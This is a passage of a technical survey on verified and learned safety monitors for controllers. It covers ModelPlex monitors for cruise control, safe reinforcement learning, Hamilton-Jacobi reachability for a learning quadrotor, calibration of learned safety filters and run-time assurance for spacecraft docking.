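ModelPlex derives different monitors from the same model. The controller monitor checks a command before it reaches the engine or the brakes. For the cruising car it passes the new acceleration a⁺ if

a⁺ = −B, or a⁺ = A and gap ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A·T²/2 + v·T)

Otherwise the backup controller brakes. The model monitor runs at the start of the next cycle and checks whether the car moved as the model predicts. If t⁺ seconds have passed, it requires

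v⁺ = v + a·t⁺, gap⁺ = gap − v·t⁺ − a·t⁺²/2 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T

and closing speeds that are not negative. After 0.1 s of acceleration from 10 m/s, for example, the gap should be 1.01 m shorter and the closing speed 10.2 m/s. Mitsch and Platzer warn that people who write such conditions by hand make small mistakes. The program contains t := 0, so it is tempting to require t⁺ = 0, but the clock has run since then.

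### When the car does not behave like the model

The proof is about the model, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that the proof protects the real machine only as far as the model is adequate. According to the overview, a main difference between ModelPlex and Simplex monitors is that ModelPlex also checks the physics.

Detecting a wrong model can come too late to prevent an accident. Suppose the car above accelerates with a gap of 11.414 m, which the test just permits. A tenth of a second later it brakes, but the road is wet and the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 5. After another tenth of a second, the closing speed is 9.9 m/s instead of the expected 9.7, and the model monitor raises an alarm. By then the gap is 9.4 m, but the car needs 16.3 m to avoid a collision, so it will hit the car ahead at about 6.5 m/s.

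*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that the monitor detects such a deviation at the earliest possible moment. The backup controller may already be unable to recover by then, so Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor. It passes a command only if every state the system could reach within the next period is in the invariant set, allowing for deviations from the model up to a stated bound. Without such a bound, no monitor could give a guarantee. This check amounts to testing a reachable set, but the prover has already reduced the test to a formula.

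The model monitor's exact equations are also useless with real sensors, because no measurement will match them perfectly. Mitsch and Platzer add tolerances for sensor error, clock drift and imprecise actuators. In a simulated water tank, the controller monitor stopped an unsafe inflow after 4 seconds. An unmodelled inflow began at 12 seconds. The controller monitor alone would have missed it, but the model monitor detected it at the next check, 2 seconds later. The inflow was small enough for the backup to keep the tank from overflowing.

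The simplest way to allow for wet roads is to put the weakest possible braking into the formula. With B = 3, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs a gap of 18.3 m before it may accelerate, instead of 11.4 m, which is far more than necessary on a dry road. Feng and colleagues keep the bounds on braking as symbols in the proof, measure the vehicle's actual acceleration during operation and tighten the bounds statistically, so the monitor becomes less restrictive as measurements accumulate. The proof has to show that a tighter bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

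### A learner that may choose only provable actions

A reinforcement learner tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, so it can crash many times before it drives well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses both monitors to prevent this, in a scheme called justified speculative control. At each step, the model monitor checks the last movement. If the movement matches the model, the learner may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. Otherwise, it may choose any action.

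ModelPlex normally responds to the same failure with the backup action, but Fulton and Platzer give the learner more freedom because they reason that a proof about a wrong model no longer justifies restricting the learner. A restriction that was sensible on a dry road may be harmful on ice. They prove that every state the learner visits is safe, during and after training, as long as the model is accurate.

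They tested the scheme on simulated cruise control with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected long-term reward for each action in each state. The acceleration test was the one derived above, with A and B swapped because they wrote the model in terms of relative acceleration. After training, they ran the learned controller from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. In the runs with faults, the simulator shortened the gap by 2 units with 5% probability. The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps.

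| Simulator | Learner | Crashes | Falls behind | Keeps a steady gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the model | Restricted | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Unrestricted | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With faults | Restricted | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With faults | Unrestricted | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The restricted learner never crashed when the model was accurate, as the theorem requires. It still drove poorly, losing the car ahead from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the unrestricted learner, but their table shows the opposite. Its advantage in driving quality was keeping a steady gap from over six times as many states.

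The experiment with faults is weaker evidence for giving the learner more freedom. Fulton and Platzer attribute all the restricted learner's crashes to the faults. But after each fault, the simulated car again moved as the model predicts, so the learner had little new physics to discover. They did not compare the learner with a version that simply brakes. They tried rewarding the learner after a failure for returning to behaviour that fits the model. At the strongest disturbance setting, this reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34.

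Once the model monitor has failed, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the run. If the next movement fits the model, the algorithm restricts the learner again, but this alone does not restore the guarantee. The fault may have left a gap shorter than the braking distance, and then even braking leads to a crash. The proof applies again from any later state where gap ≥ v²/(2B), as long as the model is accurate from then on.

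The same filter can work with a neural network that assigns a probability to each action. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains that the filter can select the most probable action that passes the test, which interferes less than switching to a backup. All these methods need the state to be described by a few meaningful numbers. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this reliance on handcrafted state descriptions a major drawback.

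### A model too simple for a racing car

A car that steers needs a more complicated model than one that only speeds up and slows down. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) tested a ModelPlex monitor on a neural network that had learned to drive a simulated racing car between waypoints by imitating a conventional path-tracking controller. The monitor checked whether the car could still reach the next waypoint within the desired range of speeds while staying in a curved strip around the ideal path.

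On an L-shaped track, the network drove well but the monitor raised repeated alarms. Some came just after the car had passed a waypoint and before it received the next one, and others when the car was not pointing at the waypoint or was gently correcting its course. Lin and colleagues trace these alarms to the model, which leaves out wheel slip and counter-steering. The alarms were correct according to the model, but a backup that intervened each time would have disrupted a safe drive. The monitor also had no information about the edges of the track, because its model describes positions only relative to the car.

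Lin and colleagues therefore added a second check that computes an over-approximation of the car's reachable set during the drive, using a program called Flow*. This check looks only a short time ahead, but its model includes the car's slip angle and it can compare the result with the track edges and obstacles. The combined monitor sorts situations into zones:

- Green: both checks pass and the network drives.
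- Yellow: only the ModelPlex check fails. The network continues to drive while the program looks for a safe state to return to.
- Red: the reachable set touches something unsafe, and a backup controller steers towards the stored safe state.

On the L-shaped track, the reachability check raised no alarms. On two tracks with curves that were missing from the training data, the car ran off the road when the network controlled it alone but stayed on the road with the combined system. The car also avoided three moving obstacles.

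This filter interrupts less because it gives up part of the guarantee. In the yellow zone, no proof covers the car beyond the short horizon. The search for a safe state uses sampling and can fail. Lin and colleagues guarantee only that the backup gets as close to its target as it can. They could have used a better model in the proof, but a more complex model requires more work from the people proving it.

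### Proving the network safe in advance

The controller monitor tests one action at a time. If a computer could show that the network's action passes this test in every state of the invariant set, the monitor would never have to intervene. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a method called VerSAILLE that turns a proved model into this question:

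invariant → controller monitor

For the cruising car, it checks whether the network ever accelerates when the gap is at least v²/(2B) but too short for the acceleration test. Accelerating at 10 m/s with a gap of 11 m would be a counterexample. The check involves the network's response to a single state, so the computer does not need to follow the car's motion. If there is no counterexample, the existing proof shows that the car stays safe for a drive of any length. Programs that follow a network and its surroundings through time usually give guarantees for only seconds, because their approximation errors accumulate.

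The acceleration test contains v², so its boundary is curved. Julian and colleagues had to approximate such boundaries with straight pieces by hand. Teuber and colleagues automated this step with Mosaic, which encloses each curve between straight pieces and splits the problem into cases that an existing tool can handle. When the tool reports a possible counterexample, Mosaic checks it against the original curve, because the approximation can produce false ones. In the aircraft case, simply expanding the logical formula could have produced up to 39 trillion separate questions, while Mosaic needed about 19,000.

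For cruise control, the analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds and either proved a network safe or found all its counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues also analysed eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, one for each previous advisory, using the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues. They considered intruders in level flight and ignored "clear of conflict" advisories. They proved two networks safe, each in under half an hour. The other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with counterexamples. In one example, the network first issues an advisory to climb and then one to descend, which leads to a near collision 6 seconds later. When intruders could climb or descend, even the two networks proved safe for level flight had counterexamples.

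Engineers can leave out the controller monitor if the analysis finds no counterexample in the whole invariant set and the system starts inside that set. Prebet and colleagues note that this is especially useful where no obvious backup exists. The proof still relies on the model of the physics, so the model monitor remains useful. Retraining the network requires a new analysis. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU units, so the method suits small controllers, not large vision or language models.

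Counterexamples can also expose problems in the training environment. Prebet and colleagues proved that a model of a car on a single highway lane is safe when reaction times and braking strength vary. They then analysed two networks trained in the simulator that came with the same case study. The simulator did not match the written specification, and the networks still had many counterexamples after the researchers tried to correct the mismatch. The controller monitor would have intervened in all these cases, and frequent intervention is a sign that a network's training should change.

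### Human effort and running cost

Mitsch and Platzer measured the sizes of several proofs and of the monitors derived from them. The last column gives how long KeYmaera X took to derive each controller monitor on a laptop.

| Model | Steps in the safety proof | Operators in the controller monitor | Time to derive it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water tank | 38 | 12 | 0.3 s |
| Cruise control | 969 | 78 | 3.3 s |
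| Speed limits | 410 | 163 | 2.1 s |
| Ground robot | 3,350 | 108 | 23.4 s |

During a drive, the cruise control monitor evaluates a formula with 78 operators, which even a modest processor can do thousands of times a second. Evaluation time grows in proportion to the formula's length. Proving such a formula for all values can take doubly exponential time, so ModelPlex does that work beforehand. Rounding could make a computer accept a value slightly past the limit, so Mitsch and Platzer replace each number with an interval that contains it, and the monitor accepts an action only if the test holds throughout those intervals. They left open how to prove the final machine code correct. A later tool, VeriPhy, generates verified programs from the models, and *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes how its developers also proved the interval arithmetic correct.

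The most demanding part is the human work of writing the model, finding the invariant and guiding the proof where automation fails. The step counts do not measure this work directly, since the prover carries out many steps itself. The proof covers all cars that fit the model, whatever their braking strength or reaction time. A car with different physics needs a new proof, and Lin and colleagues note that published proofs avoid sophisticated vehicle models for this reason. Online reachability analysis needs less human work for such vehicles but repeats its computation in every cycle.

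Researchers are automating more of the work that people do. *CESAR* (2023) computes both the invariant and the conditions for each action, including the acceleration condition for a train. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses language models, for example to propose a simple control strategy and state its assumptions before a later step translates it into formal constraints. An incorrect suggestion from a language model wastes time but does not compromise safety, because the prover rejects faulty proofs. However, the prover cannot detect when the model of a car assumes stronger brakes than the car has, so people still have to check that model against the real car.

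## A quadrotor that learns in flight: safe sets from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set numerically, whereas a person had to find the cruise control monitor's inequality before a prover could check it. For each state on a grid, a program calculates how close the system will come to breaking a constraint under the best possible control. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses this method to protect a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, while it learns to fly. Grids are practical only for systems with a few state variables, so later researchers trained neural networks to approximate the result. A monitor that uses such a network relies on a safe set that nobody has proved correct.

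### A game between control and disturbance

The method treats safety as a game. The controller chooses the action u to keep the system within its constraints, and an opponent chooses the disturbance d to push it out. The disturbance stands for everything the model does not predict, such as wind or modeling errors, and must stay within stated limits. Real disturbances are not deliberately adversarial, but a controller that can withstand the worst disturbance within the limits can withstand all the others.

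The result depends on what information each player has. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a 2017 tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues, explains the usual version, in which the disturbance can respond to the controller's current action but not to its future ones. This gives the disturbance a small advantage, which makes the guarantee conservative.

As before, φ(x) is the safety margin in state x, and the system violates no constraint while φ(x) ≥ 0. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from x onwards if both players play as well as they can:

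V(x) = min over d, max over u, of the smallest φ(x(t)) for t ≥ 0

If V(x) is at least zero, the controller can satisfy the constraints forever under any disturbance within its limits. If V(x) is negative, some disturbance leads to a violation whatever the controller does. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 therefore form the largest set in which the controller can guarantee safety. Without disturbances, this set is the viability kernel.

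To compute V, a program first considers a game that ends at time T and then works backwards. At the end, the worst remaining margin is simply the current one, so V(x, T) = φ(x). At earlier times, V solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

min{ φ(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and the gradient ∇V measures how strongly V depends on each state variable. Their product is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. Both terms in the braces must be at least zero, and one of them must equal zero. The first term cannot be negative because the smallest margin from now on cannot exceed the margin now. If the worst moment is still to come, the first term is positive, so the second must be zero, which means V stays constant while both players play their best. As T grows, V settles to a fixed value at each state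 in the safe set, and ∂V/∂t goes to zero.

The braking car from the first section provides a check. Its margin is φ = −x₁, the distance to the wall, and it needs x₂²/2 to stop from speed x₂. The smallest future margin is the distance left when it has stopped:

V = −x₁ − x₂²/2 for x₂ > 0

V is half of the earlier function h = −2x₁ − x₂², so both functions are zero on the same boundary. The gradient of V is (−1, −x₂), and V changes at the rate −x₂ − x₂·u. The largest possible rate is zero, at full braking (u = −1), as the equation requires. In state (−8, 3), V is 3.5, so the car can stop 3.5 units before the wall. In state (−8, 5), V is −4.5.

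Now suppose the road may slope, changing the car's acceleration by up to 0.2 in either direction. At worst, full braking then slows the car by only 0.8 per second, as on the wet road in the first section. V becomes −x₁ − x₂²/1.6, and the safe set shrinks.

### The learner may do anything inside the set

The value function also provides the backup controller, which always chooses the action that raises V most, or lowers it least, under the worst disturbance. Fisac and colleagues combine it with the learner in one rule:

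- If V(x) > 0, apply the learner's action.
- Otherwise, apply the action that maximises the worst-case rate of change of V.

The state moves continuously, so it can leave the safe set only by crossing the boundary V = 0, where the backup action keeps V from falling. While the state is inside the boundary, the learner can therefore apply any action. The proof does not depend on how the learner works or how often it changes.

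A computer checks the rule only at intervals, so the state can cross the boundary between two checks, as the braking car did after a tenth of a second of full throttle. An implementation therefore needs to switch at a small positive value of V or test the predicted next state.

### The cost of a grid

A grid with 100 points per state variable has 10⁴ points for two variables and 10¹² for six, so storing V at four bytes per point takes 40 kilobytes and 4 terabytes respectively. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, put the practical limit at about five variables. They mention attempts with seven on a very coarse grid, where numerical errors quickly build up. A full quadrotor model has 12 variables, for its position, orientation and their rates of change.

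Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some large systems into smaller problems that a computer can solve separately. Fisac and colleagues did something similar by hand. An existing controller on board the quadrotor kept it level and stopped it from drifting sideways, so the learner controlled only the vertical motion. This left two state variables, the altitude x₁ and the vertical speed x₂:

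x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = k·u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(x)

The thrust command u ranges from 0 to 1. To find the constants k and k₀, the researchers put the vehicle on a scale and measured how much lighter each command made it. The disturbance d(x) is the acceleration the rest of the equation leaves out. The vehicle had to stay between the floor at 0 metres and the ceiling at 2.8 metres. After solving the game on a grid, the program stored V and the backup actions in tables, so the monitor only had to look them up in flight.

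### Learning to fly from free fall

The learned controller computed thrust as a weighted sum of quantities such as altitude error, and a reinforcement learning method adjusted the weights during flight. For the first flight, Fisac and colleagues deliberately gave it a poor start by setting all the weights to zero, so the quadrotor, which was already in mid-air, immediately fell. When it reached the edge of the safe set, the backup controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor.

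For some time, control switched rapidly between the learner and the backup. This slowed the learning, because the learner could learn little about the effects of its own commands from data on the backup's actions. After about 40 seconds the learner could climb, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed a target that alternated between 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres. From then on, the backup intervened only during the steep descents, and the quadrotor did not hit the floor at any point.

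On this flight, the safe set allowed for disturbances of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. This fixed bound makes the monitor more restrictive than it usually needs to be, as does assuming the weakest possible braking in the cruise control formula. A tighter bound would restrict the learner less, but the guarantee would no longer hold if disturbances exceeded it.

### Estimating the disturbance from flight data

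To find a better bound, Fisac and colleagues compared measured accelerations with the model's predictions. Each difference is a measurement of the disturbance d at one state. They fitted a Gaussian process to these measurements, a statistical method that assumes nearby states have similar disturbances. It gives an estimate and a standard deviation σ for every state, with a larger σ where there are few measurements. They let the disturbance in the game take any value within 1.96σ of the estimate, a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

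The 95% applies to each state separately, but the safe set depends on the bounds at many states together. Fisac and colleagues limit this problem by proving that the backup controller can keep the system inside a contour V = α, with α at least zero, if the disturbance stays within its bound everywhere on that contour, even if the model is wrong elsewhere. So a quadrotor at V = 0.4 is safe under the backup controller if the bound holds everywhere on at least one contour between V = 0 and V = 0.4.

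Ideally, the monitor would track the probability that such a contour exists. The available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time, which was too slow and too coarse for use in flight. The researchers instead used a local test that computes the probability λ(x), given all measurements so far, that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound used to compute V. The learner keeps control only if V(x) > 0 and λ(x) is above a chosen threshold.

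Just after a new safe set is computed, λ is 95% everywhere. If later measurements shift the estimated disturbance by one standard deviation and σ stays the same, λ falls to 83%, or to 48% if the shift is two standard deviations. The monitor can react to such a change at once, whereas recomputing the safe set takes seconds or minutes.

The second flight showed why the test is useful. The quadrotor started with the bound of 1.5 m/s² and computed a new one after collecting 10 seconds of data. The resulting safe set was too large because the data were too sparse. As the quadrotor descended, it measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, and the monitor repeatedly made it climb even though V was positive. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size. The quadrotor then resumed following its target, and the local test triggered no more interventions.

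For the last flight, the researchers used a lighter quadrotor and a fixed bound of 2 m/s². After about 45 seconds they switched on a fan on the floor, angled slightly upwards so that it disturbed the quadrotor more at lower altitudes. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the local test, but when the test was used, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

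ModelPlex's model monitor also compares predictions with measurements, but the quadrotor's test estimates how far the model can still be trusted at the current state. Both tests need some warning before the system is beyond recovery. The fan gave that warning because its effect grew gradually as the quadrotor neared the floor, but a sudden gust just above the floor might have given none. The local test also guarantees only that V is unlikely to fall at the current state, not that the quadrotor will stay safe for the whole flight.

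### Gusts and clearance

A limit on the disturbance at each moment fits some dangers poorly. The opponent in the game may push at the limit forever, so a bound large enough to cover a brief gust also covers wind of that strength blowing forever. Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, also object that V measures clearance, which can be a poor guide to how easily a disturbance could cause an accident.

The braking car illustrates the objection. V is 3.5 both when the car is 8 units from the wall and approaching at speed 3, and when it is 3.5 units away and leaving at speed 5. In the first case, a sudden push toward the wall makes a crash unavoidable if it changes the car's velocity by slightly more than 1. In the second, the change has to be more than 7.6.

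Therefore, So and colleagues replace V with the least total disturbance effort that would cause a failure while a fixed backup is in control. The filter switches to the backup when this effort falls to a chosen budget D. They prove that no disturbance with a total effort below D can then cause a failure. The proof applies to the exact function, but for complex systems they approximate that function with a neural network, which they evaluate only by experiment.

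### Replacing the grid with a neural network

The DeepReach method of Bansal and Tomlin applies the same idea to V, using a network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. Training doesn't require known values of V, because the error can be computed from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. The training program substitutes the network's output into the equation at random states and times, then adjusts the weights to bring the left-hand side closer to zero. It also requires the estimate to equal φ at the final time, since otherwise a constant function could satisfy the equation. Training begins at the final time and gradually extends to earlier ones.

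The equation contains the gradient of V, so the network has to get the slopes right as well as the values. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope jumps from one piece to the next. Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions instead of ReLUs, which reduced the error by about a factor of ten.

They tested the method on two vehicles, one of which tries to hit the other. Three variables describe their relative position and heading, few enough to compute a reference solution on a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points. After 16 hours of training on one graphics processor, the network's unsafe set differed from the reference by 0.43% in volume. Training on a six-variable description of the same encounter took only an hour longer and gave about the same accuracy.

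Three vehicles have nine variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10¹⁸ points. Engineers usually analyse these encounters pair by pair, but this misses situations in which a pursuer forces the other two vehicles into each other. DeepReach found such situations after 20 hours of training. Neither this problem nor a ten-variable one with cars in a narrow passage had a reference solution to measure the error against.

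Later work improved the training. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, concentrate the training data on trajectories that barely avoid a violation, because a filter's accuracy matters most near the boundary. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested a learned filter on a small racing car in 30 runs of up to 25 seconds. Without the filter, the car crashed in every run, after 36 metres on average. With the filter, it never crashed and drove 187 metres on average. Thirty runs without a crash are still compatible with a true crash rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

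Other researchers apply the method to camera images, for which nobody can write down equations of motion. An encoder network first compresses each image into a short list of numbers y, which serves as the state. A second network, Q(y, u), then learns the worst future margin after action u. Its training target is

(1 − γ)·φ(y) + γ·min{ φ(y), max over u′ of Q(y′, u′) }

where y′ is the next state and γ is slightly below 1. As in the original equation, the minimum ensures that the worst future margin does not exceed the present one. This version has no opposing disturbance, and it learns from recorded transitions.

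A filter that works from images can enforce constraints that are hard to express in coordinates. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a filter to stop a robot from spilling Skittles. The same filter worked with a human operator and with controllers trained by imitation, and it rarely interfered with a controller that was already safe. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses a similar filter for a robot hand.

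### A small error at the boundary voids the guarantee

The proof that the learner may act freely inside the set requires that, at every point on the boundary, some action keeps the system inside. Suppose a network has learned the car's value function with a 10% error in one coefficient and returns −x₁ − 0.45x₂². In state (−8, 4.1) its output is 0.44, so the monitor lets the learner continue. The true value is −0.41, and the car will hit the wall even if it brakes at once.

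The filter's failure rate can differ from the 0.43% error in volume because the errors lie mostly along the boundary, where a learner that gains from driving fast will often be. DeepReach's figure also combines unsafe states marked as safe with safe states marked as unsafe, although only the first kind is dangerous. The backup chooses its action from the gradient of the learned function, so it may act wrongly even when it takes over in time. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors are inevitable and make guarantees difficult.

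Results can also depend heavily on how the filter is trained. In one task in *FAITH* (2026), a controller with a learned filter scored 99.98% on safety. When the researchers cut the maximum penalty for harm during training to a quarter of its original value, the score fell to 0.01%.

Checking the network exactly, as Damour and colleagues did for collision avoidance, is rarely possible. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025), tools that give hard guarantees for a network in a control loop can handle only a few hundred neurons, whereas DeepReach's network has 512 in each layer.

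### Calibrating the boundary

Statistical tests can handle networks of any size. An engineer can choose a threshold above zero, draw random states whose learned value exceeds it, and simulate the filtered system from each. If 3,000 runs all stay safe, with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of the states above the threshold lead to a failure. Raising the threshold makes the safe set smaller and usually lowers the failure rate.

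Conformal prediction works similarly with a predictor's errors. Given 99 past errors sorted from smallest to largest, the next error has at least a 90% probability of being no larger than the 90th. This holds for any predictor, as long as the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

A learning controller breaks this condition because it visits different states as it improves. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often a model's errors stayed within a fixed safety margin, and found that the share ranged from 0.3% to 95% depending on the controller. Earlier versions of the paper claimed a conformal safety guarantee, which was withdrawn after an audit.

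Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the margin during operation instead. After each step, their filter compares Q's predicted value with the target computed from the next image. The margin it adds to the switching threshold is set to exceed most past overestimates. If the latest overestimate exceeds the margin, the filter becomes more conservative; otherwise it becomes slightly less conservative.

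The step sizes determine the long-run error rate. With a target of 20% and a learning rate of 0.05, each miss lowers the permitted error rate by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. Four successes therefore offset one miss, and the share of misses approaches 20% even if conditions change. If the permitted error rate starts at 20%, the share of misses is within 1.7 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps.

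They tested the filter on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using only camera images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Filter | Steps with an unsafe learned value | Steps under the backup | Goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 50% target | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
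| Adaptive, 10% target | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With a 10% target, the adaptive filter resulted in one-seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed-threshold filter and used the backup only slightly more. Both filters prevented the car from reaching most of its goals. In a simpler task, where a car steered around two obstacles, the adaptive filter reduced unsafe steps from 1.2 to 0 per run under the training conditions. When the researchers disturbed both speed and steering, it reduced them only from 3.4 to 2.4.

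These figures count steps on which the learned value was too low, not collisions, so they rely on the learned function to measure its own errors. The guarantee has the same weakness. It also concerns a long-run average, so the errors could all occur near obstacles, where they matter most. When the filter has made too many errors, it hands control to the learned backup, which nobody has proved safe. Huriot and colleagues accordingly call the guarantee soft.

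### Finding and repairing errors

Monitoring can also provide data for correcting the learned function. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) work with a controller and a barrier function B trained together. To prove safety, B must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is at least zero, the sum of B and its rate of change must also be at least zero, so B may fall only slowly as it approaches zero.

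Their monitor checks these conditions at each observed state and estimates the rate of change from two successive values. If B falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in a tenth of a second, the rate is −1 and the sum is −0.5, so the monitor reports a violation although B is still positive. A monitor that recorded only collisions would miss this state. States that violate the conditions become new training data for both networks.

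In a simulation, a delivery drone had to avoid 1,024 other drones. The researchers monitored 1,000 runs, retrained the networks and evaluated them on 50 new runs. Before retraining, the drone was outside the unsafe states 93.99% of the time. This rose to 99.13% after retraining, compared with 96.61% after retraining on collisions alone. B met the condition on its rate of change 45.38% of the time before retraining and 90.66% after, or 91.67% with a variant of the monitor that predicts violations in advance.

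The repaired function B must still have been wrong in some unsafe states, because it was at least zero 100% of the time although the drone spent 0.87% of the time in such states. Yu and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee a correct result and could even make a controller worse, though they never observed this.

A filter can check a simulated trajectory instead of relying on a learned boundary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) trained a backup controller and a value function for simulated robots with more than 40 observed variables. A filter that used the value function reduced safety violations but could not guarantee safety. Another filter simulated the learned backup to check whether it could stop the car safely. Since a stopped car is safe in these tasks, a successful simulation proves that a recovery exists. A poorly trained backup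 therefore causes false alarms instead of crashes, as long as the simulator matches the real system.

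## Spacecraft docking: switching to a backup or correcting the action

When the quadrotor reached the edge of its safe set, the backup controller took over completely. A filter can instead change the proposed action just enough to make it acceptable. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tried both interventions on a simulated docking. They tested each with a region-based check and with a trajectory-based check, for a total of four filters.

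### The task and its speed limits

A small spacecraft, the deputy, approaches a second one, the chief, which circles the Earth without manoeuvring. The deputy's position relative to the chief has three coordinates: x points away from the Earth, y points in the direction of flight, and z is perpendicular to the orbital plane. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations describe the relative motion:

x″ = 3n²x + 2n·y′ + F_x/m

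y″ = −2n·x′ + F_y/m

z″ = −n²z + F_z/m

Here m is the deputy's mass (12 kg), F is the thrust, and n is the chief's angular speed of 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit every 102 minutes. The terms with n represent orbital effects. For example, 3n²x represents a further upward push on a deputy above the chief. The equations are an approximation for short distances, and Dunlap and colleagues use them up to 10 km.

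The deputy has to slow down as it gets closer. At distance r, its speed may be at most

0.2 m/s + 4n·r

This allows 4.3 m/s at 1 km, 0.6 m/s at 100 m and 0.2 m/s at contact. The speed along each axis also may not exceed 10 m/s. The thrusters deliver up to 1 newton along each axis, enough to change the speed by 0.083 m/s every second.

Dunlap and colleagues argue that the thrusters can always enforce these limits, so the constraint set is already a safe set. Their calculation leaves out the deputy's mass. With the mass included, their worst case would require 3.4 newtons, but that case is an approach at 41 m/s, which the 10 m/s limit rules out. For a deputy approaching at 10 m/s, the distance-dependent limit falls by 0.041 m/s every second. The thrusters can slow the deputy at twice that rate, so the conclusion still appears to hold.

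### Parking orbits as a place to end a recovery

A region-based check only inserts the next state into these inequalities. A trajectory-based check also needs a backup set where the simulated recovery can end. Stopping works for a car, but a spacecraft that comes to rest relative to the chief usually drifts off again. Hobbs and colleagues point out one exception, a deputy at rest directly ahead of or behind the chief, which stays there because every term in the equations is zero.

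In the model, the deputy can also circle the chief forever without using fuel. It does so if x′ = n·y/2, y′ = −2n·x and it doesn't move along z. This parking orbit is an ellipse twice as long in the direction of flight as it is high, and each lap takes 102 minutes. If the ellipse reaches 500 m above and below the chief, the deputy never comes closer than 500 m. Its speed peaks at those two points at 1.03 m/s, below the limit there of 2.25 m/s.

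Dunlap and colleagues' backup controller computes a list of parking orbits that respect the limits, steers towards the nearest point on one of them and then follows that orbit. It has to keep correcting small errors because even a slight push moves a real spacecraft off the elliptical orbit.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter for a 50 kg spacecraft that must stay at least 500 m from its target. The filter lets a proposed action run if an optimisation program finds a recovery from the predicted next state, meaning a sequence of thrusts that respects the limits and ends on a parking orbit. The search does not have to be proven reliable, because if it fails, the spacecraft can follow the last safe sequence found.

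### Finding the nearest permitted action

A switching filter passes every action until one would take the system out of the safe set. Active set invariance filtering limits how fast the system may approach the edge. It permits an action only if

h′ + α·h ≥ 0

where h is at least zero inside the safe set, h′ is the rate at which h changes under the proposed action, and α is a positive constant. Deep inside the set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. The function h is a control barrier function if at least one allowed action satisfies this condition in every state of the safe set. In the general definition, any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace α·h.

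Among the permitted actions, the filter selects the one closest to the learned controller's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to h′(x, u) + α·h(x) ≥ 0

In many vehicle models, the action enters the equations of motion linearly. The condition is then a linear inequality in u, and the search is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

For the braking car, h = −2x₁ − x₂² and h′ = −2x₂(1 + u) while the car approaches the wall. Solving the condition for u gives

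u ≤ α·h/(2·x₂) − 1

The table shows the highest acceleration that the filter permits when the car is 8 units from the wall.

| Speed | h | Limit with α = 0.5 | Limit with α = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | −0.42 | none |
| 3.9 | 0.79 | −0.95 | −0.49 |
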